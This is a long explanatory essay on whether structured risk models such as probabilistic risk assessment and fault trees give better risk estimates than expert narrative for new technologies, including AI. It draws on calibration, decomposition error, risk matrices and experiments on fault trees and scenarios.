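# Do Structured Risk Models Beat Expert Narrative for New Technologies?

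## What is being compared, and how to tell which is better

Risk assessment means judging, before harm occurs, what could go wrong with a technology or activity and how likely that is. Governments and companies rely on it when they license reactors, launch spacecraft and release AI systems. Assessors use two main methods. Some build a structured risk model, which breaks the risk into events or factors and combines them using stated rules. Others rely on expert narrative, in which a specialist studies the case and writes a prose assessment with an overall verdict but no formal breakdown.

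The best-known structured method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines diagrams of possible accidents with failure data to calculate the expected frequency of accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces PRA to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The choice of method for AI is still open, because the European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

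### What risk means

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, replaced the question "what is the risk?" with three others, which ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. For each possible accident, the answers form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and the damage it does. The paper defines the risk as the complete list of these triplets.

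Engineers often use a shorter definition, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A plant with a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills one worker has the same expected deaths, 0.1 a year, as a plant with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, but few regulators would treat them alike. Keeping the full list preserves the difference between the two plants.

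The list is finite but the possible scenarios are endless, so the dangerous accident may be one that nobody wrote down. Critics raised this objection against the Reactor Safety Study, the first large PRA, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an entry called "other" for everything the analysts had not thought of, and giving it a probability like the rest. The evidence for that probability is that no such accident has happened so far.

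In their usage, a probability is a degree of confidence, so it can apply to an event that will happen once or never. Someone who gives a mission a 0.01 chance of failing is as confident that it will fail as they would be of drawing a number no higher than 10 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A frequency, by contrast, is the share of trials in which an event occurs, which one can measure, at least in principle.

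### Parts and numbers are separate choices

Disputes over risk methods often conflate whether the assessor breaks the reasoning into explicit parts with whether the assessor attaches numbers. Some assessors do both, some do only one, and some do neither.

| | With numbers | Without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit parts** | The Reactor Safety Study | A list of how each component can fail and what would follow |
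| **No explicit parts** | "A 70 percent chance of rain" | "The risk is small" |

The Reactor Safety Study used fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which trace a first failure forward to its possible outcomes. Its analysts assigned a probability to each part of the trees and combined the probabilities.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative work until after the Challenger accident of 1986. In the meantime, it relied on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which records how each component could fail.

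By contrast, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used ten forecasts in which a weather forecaster had put a probability on rain. Whatever reasoning lay behind them, each was a direct estimate, meaning a single overall figure given without a formal breakdown. The last cell holds expert narrative in its usual form. A Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis describes the typical result of such a narrative as an adjective, such as "small", or a comparison with some other risk.

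Some risk assessments are neither purely numerical nor purely verbal. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) classes the UK's National Risk Register as semi-quantitative. The register rates very different threats on the same scales of likelihood and impact.

A study that compares a full PRA with a written verdict varies both the breakdown into parts and the use of numbers, so if the PRA does better, the cause could be either or both. To isolate the effect of structure, a study has to compare decomposition (estimating the parts separately and combining them by a rule) with a direct estimate of the same quantity. Touzet and colleagues argue that assessors need both scenarios and estimates, because estimates alone leave the picture incomplete and scenarios alone cannot support trade-offs. This claim about what each is for leaves open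 which method gives more accurate answers.

### A small fault tree

Suppose a hospital wants to know the chance that an operating theatre loses power in a given year. The analyst starts from that unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to its causes.

```
Theatre loses power                     OR gate
 ├─ Mains and backup both fail          AND gate
 │    ├─ Mains supply fails             0.1
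 │    └─ Generator fails to start       0.02
 └─ Theatre switchboard burns out       0.001
```

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US nuclear regulator's manual on the method, define the two gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. If the inputs are independent, the probability at an AND gate is their product:

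0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

At the OR gate, the analyst takes the chance that neither branch occurs and subtracts it from one:

1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.001) = 0.002998

That is about 1 in 330 a year. Adding the branches gives 0.003. Vesely and colleagues recommend this shortcut for rare events because it is usually within 10 percent of the true figure when the total is below 0.1, and any error is an overestimate.

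The tree also shows where a remedy would help most. Two-thirds of the total comes from the branch with the mains and the generator. A second generator, equally reliable and independent of the first, would cut that branch to 0.00004 and the total to roughly 0.001, nearly all of it from the switchboard.

The result depends on the assumption that the mains and the generator fail independently. Suppose one mains failure in ten comes from a flood that also disables the generator in the basement. The chance that the generator fails when the mains has failed is then 0.118, where the tree had 0.02, and the total rises to about 0.013, more than four times the first answer. The original arithmetic was correct, but the analyst had left out the flood. Vesely and colleagues warn about such dependencies and advise that, where they matter, the results should be used to compare designs and not as absolute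 figures. But the comparison can also be wrong. A second generator in the same basement would flood too, so adding it would lower the total by only about 14 percent, compared with two-thirds in the original tree.

### Tests of a better judgment

"Better" can mean several things, and a method may do well on one count and badly on another.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an analyst is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they put at 10 percent will happen. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found the forecasters overconfident at the top of their scale. Rain followed at most half of the forecasts in every band, including the one from 80 to 100 percent.

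Calibration alone is too easy a test. A weather forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the base rate of rain (how often it has rained in comparable cases) every day, without indicating which days will be wet. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, use "discrimination" for the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

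The Brier score puts both qualities into one figure. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The University of Virginia Library, in *A Brief on Brier Scores*, writes the yes-or-no version as

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

with N forecasts f and outcomes o. Suppose an analyst gives four rocket engines chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of failing a test firing, and only the first one fails. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, and the score is 0.42 / 4 = 0.105. Most of the penalty comes from the 0.6 given to an engine that worked. An analyst who knew only that one engine in four fails, and who said 0.25 every time, would have scored 0.1875.

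Brier's original version adds the gaps for both classes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures for yes-or-no questions. His ten forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30 percent each time would have scored 0.42. Merkle and Hartman describe how the score splits into the uncertainty of the situation, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. In Brier's example the uncertainty is 0.42, so the forecaster's discrimination exceeded any miscalibration by 0.23.

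An expert narrative that ends in "the risk is small" has no number to put into this formula. To score it, researchers must also ask the expert for a probability, often through expert elicitation (a set procedure for obtaining one), so the result reflects both the expert and the procedure.

Agreement between teams can be checked without outcome data. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. If two competent teams receive the same plant and the same data but produce very different figures, the difference comes from the teams. Close agreement proves less, because both teams may have left out the same hazard, such as a flood.

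Another test of an assessment is whether it identified an accident's sequence of events in advance, which investigators can check after the accident. Prose can pass this test as well as a diagram can. A fault tree can miss the sequence too because, as Vesely and colleagues say, it covers only the faults that its analyst judged most credible. The check must also consider how high the assessors ranked the sequence, because otherwise a long enough list of conceivable accidents would always pass.

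Finally, the result has to be usable, because Kaplan and Garrick see the purpose of risk analysis as informing a decision. A hospital manager who doubts the 0.02 for the generator can replace it with 0.2 and see the total rise from 0.003 to 0.021. With a narrative, the manager would first have to work out how much the verdict depended on the generator. Jackson and colleagues see the same difficulty in the literature on catastrophic AI risk, which is mostly qualitative and hard to use for ranking threats or choosing between safeguards. But numbers can also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports, a problem known as false precision. The figure 0.002998, for example, has four significant digits, when the hospital's evidence justified at most one.

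### Why rare events resist scoring

Calibration and discrimination are the most direct tests of accuracy, and they need events. The accidents that matter most supply very few.

Suppose model A puts the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 100 a year, and model B puts it at 1 in 10,000. Thirty years pass without one. The chance of this is 0.99 to the power 30, or 0.74, if A is right, and 0.9999 to the power 30, or 0.997, if B is right. The record therefore favours B by about 1.35 to 1, which is only weak evidence even though the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. If one of the two models is right, someone who began with no preference should now give B a 57 percent chance of being that model, and someone who began by thinking A ten times as likely as B should still think it more than seven times as likely. It would take about 300 years without an accident for the record to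 favour B by 20 to 1.

The Brier score is no help here, because it is based on squared errors, which barely differ between one tiny probability and another. Over the thirty years without an accident, A scores 0.0001 and B scores almost exactly zero, so both look excellent. If the accident had happened in one of those years, A would have scored 0.0328 and B 0.0333, which is nearly a tie, even though that record would favour A by about 75 to 1.

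*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) uses an example with mice to show what we can learn when no harm is observed. If a hundred mice receive a low dose of a chemical and none falls ill, the experiment rules out a high rate of illness but doesn't show which low rate is the true one.

Engineers can supplement a plant's short operating record with other evidence. Kaplan and Garrick combined general knowledge of a plant's design, its own operating history, and the experience of similar plants. A hundred similar plants accumulate 300 plant-years of experience in three calendar years. A structured model can also be checked part by part, which takes less time because the parts fail more often than the whole system. The hospital can check its 0.1 for the mains supply within a decade or two, long before it could check the 0.003 for the whole system. But these checks don't test the rule for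 combining the parts, which failed to account for the flood.

A new technology weakens each of these aids because it has little operating history and there is no settled view of which older systems count as similar. The system also keeps changing. Vesely and colleagues insist that a modified system needs a fresh analysis, so an earlier version's accident-free record is weaker evidence about the current one. Analysts using PRA assume they can specify in advance how a system can fail, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings. Touzet and colleagues add that developers fit these systems to data instead of assembling them from parts they designed, and so have no full blueprint from which to derive a fault tree.

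Kaplan and Garrick would answer that people need probability most when data are scarce, since they have nothing else to reason with. That is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to estimate, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. They include an "other" entry for accidents that nobody has imagined, but the evidence for it comes from years without such an accident, and a new technology has few of those. After two accident-free years, the record favours model B over model A by only 1.02 to 1, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on what the assessors believed at the start.

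## Theory: when breaking a risk into parts reduces error and when it adds error

The argument for a structured model is that people judge small, familiar parts of a risk better than a large, unfamiliar whole. Even if they do, the combined answer can be worse than a direct estimate, because the errors in the parts combine too.

### How multiplying factors compounds their errors

Estimates of rare events tend to be wrong by a factor, such as 2 or 10. Analysts therefore measure the error in logarithms to base 10, where a factor of 10 counts as 1 and a factor of 2 counts as about 0.3. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and when independent errors add, it is their squares that add up. For five factors, each with an error of 0.3:

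total error² = 5 × 0.3² = 0.45

Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, and gets 1 in 10,000. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the product's base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.67, which corresponds to a factor of about 4.7. The true figure then has about a two in three chance of lying between 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 2,100. If all five estimates were off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but the product is still less certain than any one factor.

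Adding estimates can reduce relative error. Suppose an accident has five equally likely causes, any of which is enough, and the analyst judges the probability of each to within a factor of 2. The total is then typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.5, because the errors average out. If one cause dominates the total, the error is roughly the error in that cause. Uncertainty in a fault tree therefore builds up mainly at the AND gates, where the analyst multiplies probabilities.

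### Errors that lean the same way

All this assumed that the errors were independent. They often aren't, because the same person may judge every factor from the same data and with the same outlook. An engineer who underestimates how often the mains supply fails may well underestimate how often the generator fails too. This is a separate problem from the flood that disables both, because the engineer's errors can be correlated even if the mains and the generator fail independently.

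Correlation adds a term for every pair of factors. Five factors make ten pairs, and with a correlation of 0.5 each pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.09:

total error² = 0.45 + 10 × 0.09 = 1.35

The square root is 1.16, a factor of about 14.5. The analyst's estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but there is now a two in three chance that the true risk lies between 1 in 145,000 and 1 in 690. The change can't be seen in the model, because the factors and their product are the same as before.

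A shared bias can be just as damaging. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two factors that are each 20 percent too high, which makes their product 44 percent too high. If an analyst overstates each of five factors by half, the product is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the true value. Averaging more estimates from people with the same bias would not remove it.

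Decomposition can also make estimates too low. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites several writers who argue that multiplying a chain of steps reliably underestimates the probability of an event. One possible reason is that forecasters hesitate to call any step nearly certain. If ten steps each deserve a probability of 0.95 and a cautious forecaster gives each 0.85, the product is about 0.20 when it should be about 0.60.

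The events may also depend on each other. *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) gives the example of six statements that each have a 0.8 chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.26, but if their relationship is unknown, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Multiplying is valid if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened, but those probabilities are harder to estimate.

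### When a direct estimate wins

The same arithmetic gives the break-even point. With five factors and independent twofold errors, decomposition beats a direct estimate only if the direct estimate is typically off by more than 4.7-fold. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, that threshold rises to 14.5-fold. An expert who can judge the whole risk to within threefold would gain from splitting it into five factors with independent errors only if they could judge each factor to within about 1.6-fold.

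In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a formula for the random error of a decomposed probability estimate from the characteristics of its component judgments, and compared it with the error of a direct assessment.

A small example shows what such a comparison involves. An analyst wants the chance that a rocket will launch on schedule, and splits the question by whether the weather is fair, which has a probability of 0.5. The answer is a weighted average:

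P(launch) = P(fair) × P(launch if fair) + P(foul) × P(launch if foul)

Suppose an analyst estimates a launch's chances by combining a weather forecast with separate judgments for fair and foul weather, and every judgment, including a direct estimate, has an independent error of 0.1. If fair and foul weather are equally likely and the analyst gives the launch a 0.6 chance in fair weather and 0.4 in foul, the error in the combined estimate is about 0.07. This is smaller than the direct estimate's error because the analyst has in effect averaged two separate judgments. If the chances are instead 0.9 and 0.1, the combined estimate's error is about 0.11, which is larger than the direct estimate's, because the launch now depends mostly on the weather and most of any error in the forecast carries into the answer.

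The example assumes that the judgments are equally good in both cases. But an analyst who knows the weather may find it easier to judge the launch when the weather matters more. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) calls a related assumption unreasonable. Earlier analyses had assumed that the quality of the component judgments stays the same as the analyst splits a question more finely. If quality can change, decomposition is never worthwhile in some cases, always worthwhile in others, and in others helps only near some best number of parts.

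MacGregor and Armstrong say that breaking an estimate into parts should help when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not strongly correlated in the same direction. They tested this on 280 people, who estimated ten quantities either directly or in parts. Direct estimates of the yearly number of US car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for estimates built from parts. The result was reversed for the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, where direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 4.9 and decomposed ones by a factor of 47. They attribute the reversal to parts that were no easier to judge than the whole and errors that were not independent.

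Across the ten problems, decomposition helped on five of the six very large quantities and hurt on three of the four smaller ones. An accident probability of one in a million is also extreme and uncertain, so by the researchers' reasoning it should be a good candidate for decomposition. But none of the ten quantities was a probability, and the participants already knew something about cars, coins and presidents. The parts of a new technology's risk may be as unfamiliar as the whole. In a 2006 review quoted in the forum post, Lawrence and colleagues note that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are that unfamiliar, or when the extra judgments tire people out.

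### Pathways that nobody listed

So far the parts have covered the whole risk. If a fault tree is missing a branch, better estimates of the other branches can't correct the error. The hospital's tree gave a 0.003 chance a year that the operating theatre loses power. Suppose there is also a 0.005 chance a year that a fire in the cable duct, which the analyst never considered, cuts the power. Even if every number in the tree is correct, its total is less than half the true figure of about 0.008.

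Omitting a cause of an accident always lowers the estimate, so this error doesn't cancel out over many trees. A manager who makes a direct estimate by counting power losses at similar hospitals includes the cable fires without having thought of them, because the count covers every cause. Where a relevant base rate exists, a direct estimate therefore has an advantage that adding detail to the tree can't replace. For a new technology there may be no such count, and an expert who estimates the overall risk from general knowledge may overlook the same cause as the analyst who builds the tree.

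Drawing the tree also helps because a colleague can inspect it and ask about a missing cause, such as fire. But the diagram may make the list of causes look complete. In experiments with pruned fault trees, people tended to underestimate how much was missing.

### The chance that the model itself is wrong

A missing branch is one example of a wider problem, which is that the whole argument behind a number may be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the accident if the argument is sound. Let X be the accident and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

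P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 1 in a million chance of an accident, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is seriously wrong, in which case the chance of an accident is 1 in 100. The case where the model is wrong adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, to the risk. The case where it is right adds just under 1 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

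The correction matters only for low probabilities, as the same two assumptions show when applied to other calculated risks.

| Risk according to the model | Risk after allowing for a faulty model |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 11 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 in 1 million |

Reducing the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the overall estimate only from 11 in a million to about 10 in a million, because the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument behind the calculation is wrong. Lowering the estimate further requires a more reliable argument.

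Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the times they give a drug. Neither figure measures risk models, and biomedical papers may fail more often than physics calculations. But a retraction rate misses errors that nobody found or that weren't bad enough to withdraw the paper, so it is closer to a lower bound on the share of flawed papers.

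"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible faults in an argument into theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the physicists understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and they had predicted between 4 and 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because of its theory, since nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The paper's example of a calculation error is the spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

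The risk assessments for particle colliders show how these small chances add up. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did turn out to be flawed. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after the collider had run for five years, and their bound was even lower, at under 1 in a trillion per year.

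The weakest number in the formula is the chance of an accident if the argument is unsound. A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion. A misprint in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge more likely to fall than other bridges. In the hospital-sized example above, setting this chance at 1 in a million would leave the answer at 1 in a million, while setting it at 1 in 100 would raise the answer elevenfold. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is usually the hardest to estimate, but they argue that crude values are enough to show when a calculation can't be trusted at face value. A structured model of a very rare event therefore ends up depending on a person's direct estimate of how likely the event would be if the model were useless.

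One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but reply that when a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. They also accept that no argument can remove the doubt entirely, but answer that independent arguments can shrink it. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) combined arguments in this way, so it fails only if several different pieces of physics are wrong. Giddings and Mangano argued that any microscopic black holes would decay. They also argued that black holes that did not decay would probably keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown the danger. If both claims were wrong, they argued, the long lives of dense stars still showed that the holes would grow too slowly to matter.

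Even so, a number can hide the limits of such an argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. This may be a fair statement of what the physics implies if the physics is correct, but as a statement of overall confidence it would require the chance of a relevant mistake anywhere in the argument to be almost unimaginably small.

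Expert narratives can contain the same kinds of mistake. A written argument that an accident is "practically impossible" can rest on a bad theory as easily as a fault tree can, and its steps are harder to check. The advantage of a direct estimate is that an expert who says "1 in 10,000" may already have allowed for being wrong, although nobody else can tell whether they did.

### Risk matrices

Some organisations avoid precise numbers by rating the likelihood and severity of each hazard on short scales and reading a priority from a table called a risk matrix. Cox (2009), in *Limitations of Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices*, describes how these matrices spread to fields such as terrorism analysis, highway construction and climate risk. A risk matrix is a structured model because it has parts and a rule for combining them. Cox showed in 2008 that this rule can rank risks in the wrong order.

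The simplest risk matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard gets high priority if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.49 | 0.98 | Medium | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |

The matrix ranks Q above P, although P's expected loss is nearly double Q's. A third hazard with probability 0.01 and severity 0.51 also counts as medium, but its expected loss is about 1/94 of P's. The categories discard most of the information the assessors had.

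The errors get worse when more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose the probability and severity of every hazard on a list add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.05 and severity 0.70 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.035. One with 0.375 for both is rated low, but its expected loss is 0.14, four times as much. On this list, every hazard rated low has a larger expected loss than every hazard rated medium, so a manager would do better choosing at random. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless". In a passage quoted by the information company Wolters Kluwer, he adds that matrices can be very useful when probability and severity rise together, but that the opposite pattern may be common in practice.

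The practitioner Talbot replies that Cox's points are valid for poorly designed matrices, and that people rarely if ever use two-by-two grids in practice. Finer grids reduce the errors but don't remove them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox of two fuel systems rated under a US military standard. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably rate the first as a medium risk and the second as high, even though the first leaks about 52 pounds a week.

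Expected loss isn't the only reasonable way to rank hazards, as Kaplan and Garrick's comparison of two plants showed. Dread of large accidents might be another reason to fix P before Q, which makes the matrix's ranking of them even harder to defend. In the fuel case, a manager might have good reasons to worry more about one large leak, but the matrix doesn't record them. An expert who wrote a paragraph comparing the two leaks would at least have had a chance to notice that one was five times bigger.

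### Ways to state ignorance

The opposite complaint is that a single probability is too precise for a technology that nobody understands. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that probability handles randomness well and ignorance badly. His example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you have not seen.

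If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, there are three reasonable answers to how likely the next roll is to show a star. You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a fair estimate of the probability. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

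For expert judgments, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

Lohn applies this to a study in which one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe (0.4995) and the worried group had almost none (0.0015), with ignorance making up the rest. Their disagreement would then be entirely about the evidence against catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because the study didn't collect these numbers, but two extra questions to each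 expert would have shown whether it was true.

However, the conversion to probability leaves out ignorance. If an expert is almost completely ignorant about a catastrophe but has slight evidence for it and none against it, the conversion oddly gives the catastrophe a probability of 1.

The result can also depend on the rule used to combine experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts assign 15 and 20 percent belief to a catastrophe and the remaining 85 and 80 percent to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, the standard method, divides the conflicting belief proportionally between the two outcomes and gives a Belief in catastrophe of about 4 percent. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

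Bayes' theorem gives the same 4 percent as Dempster's rule if both experts started from an even chance, because 15 and 20 percent then both count as evidence of safety. If they instead started from a base rate of 1 percent, and separate evidence raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent, Bayes' theorem gives about 81 percent. The starting point matters far more here than the choice between the two rules, and a triplet doesn't record it.

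Defenders of probability reply that it can already express ignorance, because someone who is unsure about a probability can put a distribution over its possible values. For the die, suppose each unseen side has a 1 in 3 chance of having a star. The chance of rolling a star is then 1/6 if none of them does and 4/6 if all three do, which matches Belief and Plausibility. The distribution also gives 4/6 only a 1 in 27 chance of being right, and has an average of 1/3, the same as Lohn's probability. Lohn notes that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as bounds on a probability once conflicting sources are combined, so the match isn't general.

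Cooke argues for using distributions instead of bare ranges. If an expert says that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5, he sees no good reason not to put a distribution over the interval and take its average. He also quotes the US nuclear regulator's 1983 guide to PRA, which warns that carrying bare ranges through an analysis generally leads to unrealistic results. For example, with the five factors from earlier, multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range from 32 times too low to 32 times too high, while treating the errors as independent gives a typical error of a factor of 4.7. To judge which is nearer the truth, an analyst needs a distribution and a statement about how the errors are correlated.

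Someone who gives equal weight to an annual accident risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000 should put the probability of an accident at about 1 in 200 a year. This average is well above 1 in 1,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, because the higher risk dominates it. It can be used in a decision and, once enough events have occurred, to calculate a Brier score. A pair of Belief and Plausibility values doesn't provide a single forecast to score. Lohn says he proposes these measures mainly to help people think and communicate about risk, not to improve accuracy. He allows that they could prove less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice using.

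He objects that distributions impose a structure the evidence rarely justifies. The die example partly supports this objection. If each unseen side has a 1 in 2 chance of having a star, the average rises from 1/3 to 5/12, and you can't tell from the sides you've seen which assumption is right. An analyst can report both averages along with the range from 1/6 to 4/6, which holds under either assumption.

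## Controlled experiments on fault trees, scenarios and analytic techniques

Combining estimates arithmetically does not test whether the estimates are good. Experiments can test how well people estimate when given a fault tree, a scenario or an analytic procedure. Researchers can give two groups the same problem, vary only how they present it, and check the answers against the truth, or at least against rules that any true set of answers must obey.

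### Removing branches from a fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a tree leaves out. The full tree had seven main branches for why a car might fail to start: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same with a tree that was missing three of the branches.

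Removing branches from the fault tree doesn't change why cars fail, so the cases from the missing branches should all move to "all other problems". Suppose people who see the full tree put 10 of the 100 cases there and 40 under the three branches that the short tree omits. People who see the short tree should then put 50 under "all other problems".

In the experiment, both college students and experienced garage mechanics assigned far too few cases to unlisted causes when branches were left out of the fault tree. If 50 cases in the example belong to unlisted causes but people assign only 30 there, the other 20 end up in the remaining branches. The short tree therefore understates how much is unknown and overstates the known causes. A garage that ordered spare parts based on it would buy too many batteries.

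Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch drew a larger share of the cases when they split it in two. An analyst who divides "human error" into mistakes by operators and mistakes by maintenance crews, but leaves "equipment failure" whole, may therefore get a higher total for human error without learning anything about the plant. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, cite experiments by Mandel with a similar result. Undergraduates forecast terrorism either as a whole or as two cases, attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else. The two forecasts added up to 2.4 times the single one, although they covered the same events. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

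Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't fully account for branches missing from a fault tree. The first is availability, meaning people don't think of causes they aren't shown. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs, which may lead people to put a loose wire under "battery" when the ignition branch is missing. The third is credibility, because people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation. Availability calls for asking people to list causes before they see the tree, and ambiguity calls for clearer labels. If credibility is to blame, readers are making a sensible inference about the author, and a competent-looking tree will mislead them more than a crude one.

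According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people with more domain knowledge were more accurate and less biased than people with less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

The car experiment compared one fault tree with another, so it doesn't show that fault trees are worse than prose. A written list of reasons why a car won't start could mislead in the same way if it left out the ignition. But the experiment undermines the hope that an "other" branch will make up for omissions by itself. Kaplan and Garrick's entry for unimagined accidents needs a probability, and people who have just studied a list of imagined accidents tend to set that probability too low.

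### Adding detail to a story

A written scenario can mislead in the opposite way, because each added detail can make it more convincing even though it can't make the scenario more likely. By the conjunction rule, the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them does.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would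 suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

The gap was smaller when forecasters at the same congress considered oil. They gave a 0.22 percent chance to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36 percent chance to that fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Each forecaster in Istanbul rated only one version of the question, so no individual broke the rule. Only the two groups' averages conflict, and the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Reading about the invasion may have made forecasters too confident. Alternatively, those who saw only the bare question may have forgotten about Poland and set the chance of a suspension too low. In that case, the scenario did what a fault tree is supposed to do, by supplying a route to the outcome that a direct estimate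 had missed. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to set a probability.

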